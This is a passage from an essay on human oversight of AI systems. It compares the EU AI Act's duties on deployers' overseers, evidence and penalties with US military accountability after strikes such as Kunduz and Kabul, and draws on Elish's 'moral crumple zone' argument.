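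The delay has done little harm so far because the duty on overseers does not apply until December 2027. The chapter on penalties, including fines, has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). But an authority that opens in late 2027 will have no experience of judging overseers, and a retailer with stores in several countries may face regular inspections in one country and none in another.

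### What an inspector could verify

An inspector who visits the supermarket could ask for several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the overseer on each shift | Somebody held the job | Whether she also had other work to do |
| Training records | What she attended, and when | Whether she learned anything |
| Written power to override | Her formal authority | Whether managers reverse her decisions |
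| Number of cases and hours worked | The time available for each case | How she used that time |
| Override logs | How often she disagreed with the tool | Whether she was right |
| Results with planted errors | Her detection rate in a test | Whether she does as well on an ordinary day |

Article 26(2) does not require the supermarket to create any of these records. The automatic logs that it must keep for at least six months may not show who overrode a result. Remote biometric identification systems are the only ones whose logs must identify the people who checked a result under the Act. If an applicant complains seven months after his rejection, the supermarket may already have deleted the logs.

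An authority that wants to fine the supermarket will probably also have to prove that the recruiter lacked competence, because Article 26 only requires a deployer to cooperate. Under Article 16, by contrast, a provider must demonstrate that its system complies when an authority makes a reasoned request.

The GDPR is stricter than the AI Act about who must prove compliance. After hackers stole the data of millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice held in December 2023 that the theft alone did not prove the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its measures were appropriate. By the same reasoning, one missed error would not prove that a recruiter is incompetent, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule requiring her employer to prove that she is competent.

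Attendance is easy to prove with a signed and dated record, but competence can change from month to month. If an applicant complains about an October rejection and the inspector tests the recruiter in March, after a model update and five more months of practice, the result is weak evidence of how competent the recruiter was in October.

Small tests are also imprecise. If the recruiter finds six of ten planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83% (a 95% confidence interval). If she finds 30 of 50, the range narrows to about 46% to 72%. She may also concentrate harder when she knows an inspector is watching.

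Inspectors will find it much easier to prove that a workload was impossible than that an overseer was incompetent. If the supermarket's records show that the recruiter had 39 seconds for a review that takes four minutes, inspectors don't need to test the recruiter's competence. The first cases under Article 26(2) will probably concern deployers that failed to assign overseers or to give them the authority and time they needed.

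### Penalties under other laws

In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, the Italian arm of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million over its management of couriers. Among other breaches, Foodinho had not ensured that couriers could get a person to reconsider automated decisions, including ones that denied them work. Nobody can tell how much of the fine was for that breach.

Judges found that Uber's human review was little more than symbolic and ordered the company to give two drivers the information they were due. Uber did not provide all of it, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered the company to pay €584,000. The penalty was for disobeying the earlier order, not for the poor review.

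Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 in September 2025 for failing to explain adequately why it had automatically rejected credit card applications from people with good credit ratings. The fine is almost ten times the German maximum for withholding an explanation required by Article 86 of the AI Act. Where both data protection law and the AI Act apply, an applicant's complaint may be more effective if made to a data protection authority.

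### How armed forces check themselves

Some American weapons must pass a senior review. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09 gave officials a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions for that review and a working group to help them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the review under the earlier version "incredibly rigorous", though cyber weapons were exempt.

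Approval before fielding cannot show whether a crew is still competent three years later, or whether the software is still the same. International law requires parties to Additional Protocol I to review the legality of new weapons, and The Cove suggests a further review of targeting software whenever its model changes. It also proposes a written record after each AI-recommended strike, listing the model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. Records this detailed would help a civilian inspector checking a recruitment office, but they are probably rare there.

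Commanders inspect the units below them. A new company commander in the active US Army normally faces an inspection within 90 days of taking over. Inspectors general can examine a unit from outside its immediate chain of command, but they belong to the same armed force. A unit may also prepare for an inspection as it would for an exam. The Patriot crews of 2003 had passed the Army's checks.

After an accident, the American armed forces can hold two separate investigations. Safety investigators look for causes and can promise witnesses confidentiality, and commanders may not use the protected evidence for discipline. Legal investigators gather evidence that commanders can use for discipline, and Pentagon rules require a legal investigation after every friendly-fire incident. Keeping the two separate helps safety investigators hear from operators who would otherwise stay silent.

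The AI Act has no comparable arrangement. A deployer must report a serious incident to the same authority that can fine the deployer. If the recruiter admits that she stopped reading applications properly in June, she may be giving evidence against her employer, and the employer is likely to resent it.

### Reprimands, courts-martial and command responsibility

A commander who finds fault can give a subordinate extra training, reprimand him, remove him from his post or start court-martial proceedings. Under American military law, dereliction of duty is a crime if a person knew, or should have known, of a duty and neglected it. But the Manual for Courts-Martial excludes ineptitude, such as that of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training and still fails to qualify. By the same rule, an operator who did his best but misread a screen has not committed this offence, and the question is then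 why he was assigned to that job.

In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The aircraft had moved to avoid a suspected missile, and its targeting system then pointed to an empty field instead of the intended building. The crew chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description they had received. Sixteen service members, including a general, faced administrative measures such as reprimands and removal from command. The military brought no criminal charges because it concluded that nobody had meant to strike a hospital.

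After a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, including seven children, nobody was disciplined. The Air Force's inspector general found confirmation bias and communication failures but no violation of the law. Individuals can be held responsible under military law, but these two cases suggest that honest mistakes rarely lead to criminal prosecution.

Command responsibility can extend liability further up the chain of command. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes committed by forces under his effective control if he knew or had reason to know about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or refer them for prosecution. The crimes must also result from his failure to control those forces properly. The United States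 has not joined the court, but command responsibility is also part of customary international law.

Article 28 fits machine errors poorly, because it depends on a crime by a subordinate. A weapon cannot commit a crime, and an operator who honestly mistakes a school for a barracks usually lacks the intent that a war crime requires. A commander could be liable if he knew his staff were approving targets with reckless disregard for civilians and did nothing. But the court would have to accept that recklessness is enough, which lawyers dispute. He would probably not be liable for training them poorly. The court has also set a demanding standard of proof. In 2018 its appeals judges acquitted the Congolese leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, partly because the trial judges had misjudged which measures he could reasonably have taken.

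### What outsiders can find out

Under section 7(c) of the memorandum NSPM-11, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States or its officials. Such clauses are routine in presidential orders, but this one means a family harmed by an AI-assisted strike cannot sue on the basis of the memorandum. American law also bars most claims over combat.

The memorandum does make commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable", but only for duties concerning free speech, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance, privacy and civil liberties; the passage does not mention mistaken targets. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" even to those rights.

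Congress can ask questions on the public's behalf. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Gallego gave the Pentagon two weeks to explain how it would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons or by AI targeting recommendations (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). He also asked whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. A single senator's letter cannot compel an answer, but Congress as a whole can hold hearings and withhold money.

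Investigators' findings also often stay secret, as with the Minab school. The military published a redacted report on Kunduz, but The New York Times had to sue to obtain part of the Kabul investigation. Some secrecy protects intelligence sources, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether an operator, a commander or a database was at fault.

Companies can keep secrets too, but not from an inspector with the power to demand documents. An official from outside the supermarket can see the recruiter's override logs, even though the job applicant may never see them.

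### Elish's moral crumple zone

The AI Act and military law also differ in whom they punish:

| Who | AI Act | American armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer or operator | No fine, though her employer may discipline her | Reprimand, loss of post or court-martial |
| Superior | No personal penalty for the staffing failure | The same, plus command responsibility for subordinates' crimes |
| Organisation | Fine and orders to correct | No fine, but orders from above and pressure from Congress |
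| Supplier | Fine for breaching a provider's duties | Possible loss of contracts |

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even if that person had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human operator absorbs the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

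One of her cases is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. American accident investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers weakly and failing to deal with their complacency about automation. Uber had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

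Elish's argument applies even if Vasquez was at fault, because it is about how much of the blame she bore compared with the people who decided that one person could watch an almost uneventful road for hours.

The military record supports Elish only in part. The Army board's recommended reprimand for the Patriot tactical director, who had followed his training, fits her argument closely. In the Kunduz case, the measures applied to people ranging from the aircrew to a general. In the Kabul case, nobody took the blame, which spared the operators but left the victims' relatives with no one who had to answer for the deaths.

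On paper, the AI Act avoids the problem by fining the deployer and not the overseer. German authorities apparently do not have to identify a manager at fault first, because the implementing law sets aside the usual rule that a company's fine depends on an offence by one of its leading people. But the supermarket can still dismiss the recruiter after it pays the fine, or may blame her to avoid paying. Its best defence is that it assigned a trained person with written authority, who then failed to follow the procedure. Good records of her training would strengthen that defence, even if she had 39 seconds for each application.

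An authority can resist this by asking whether a competent person could have caught the error with the time and information the recruiter had. If not, the supermarket is responsible for the failure. Article 26(2) supports this approach because it requires the supermarket to support the recruiter as well as train her.

### Too vague to enforce, or too expensive to specify

Critics of the civilian duty can object that nobody should be fined €15 million for misjudging what counts as "necessary". The objection has some legal force, because EU law requires penalties to rest on rules whose effects people can foresee. A company that gives its recruiter two days of training, for example, cannot know whether an authority will require five days.

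European law uses open terms like "necessary" elsewhere, though. Employers must give workers "adequate" safety training, and the GDPR requires "appropriate" security, which authorities have enforced with many fines. Courts accept open terms if a careful company, with professional advice, can work out what they require. The meaning of "necessary" should become clearer as authorities issue guidance and decide cases. Until then, they can reserve fines for obvious failures, such as an overseer who has no way to stop the system, and use orders for the rest. This argument is weaker for borderline companies, which will have to pay for advice before anyone can tell them exactly what the law requires.

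Lawmakers could remove the uncertainty by fixing training hours and reviewer numbers, but such rules could overburden deployers. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act already demands too much for high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments only delayed the problem. For the family firm with 600 applications a year, a compulsory 40-hour course would cost €1,400 in paid time, as much as a year of reviews. A fixed ratio of reviewers to applications would also be wrong for most systems, because a benefit claim takes longer to read than a job application. Detailed figures also do not guarantee enough staff, as the US Navy's short-handed ships show.

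These are good reasons not to write one staffing table for every high-risk system, but much weaker reasons for not requiring deployers to keep evidence. A deployer could record who oversees the system, what she may do without asking, how many cases she handles in an hour, and how she performed on a set of planted errors. The family firm could do this in a few hours a year, and the number of test cases could rise with the size of the deployer and the harm a mistake would cause. Authorities could encourage such records without new EU legislation. In Germany, the coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency already has the job of offering training and recommendations on how to check compliance.
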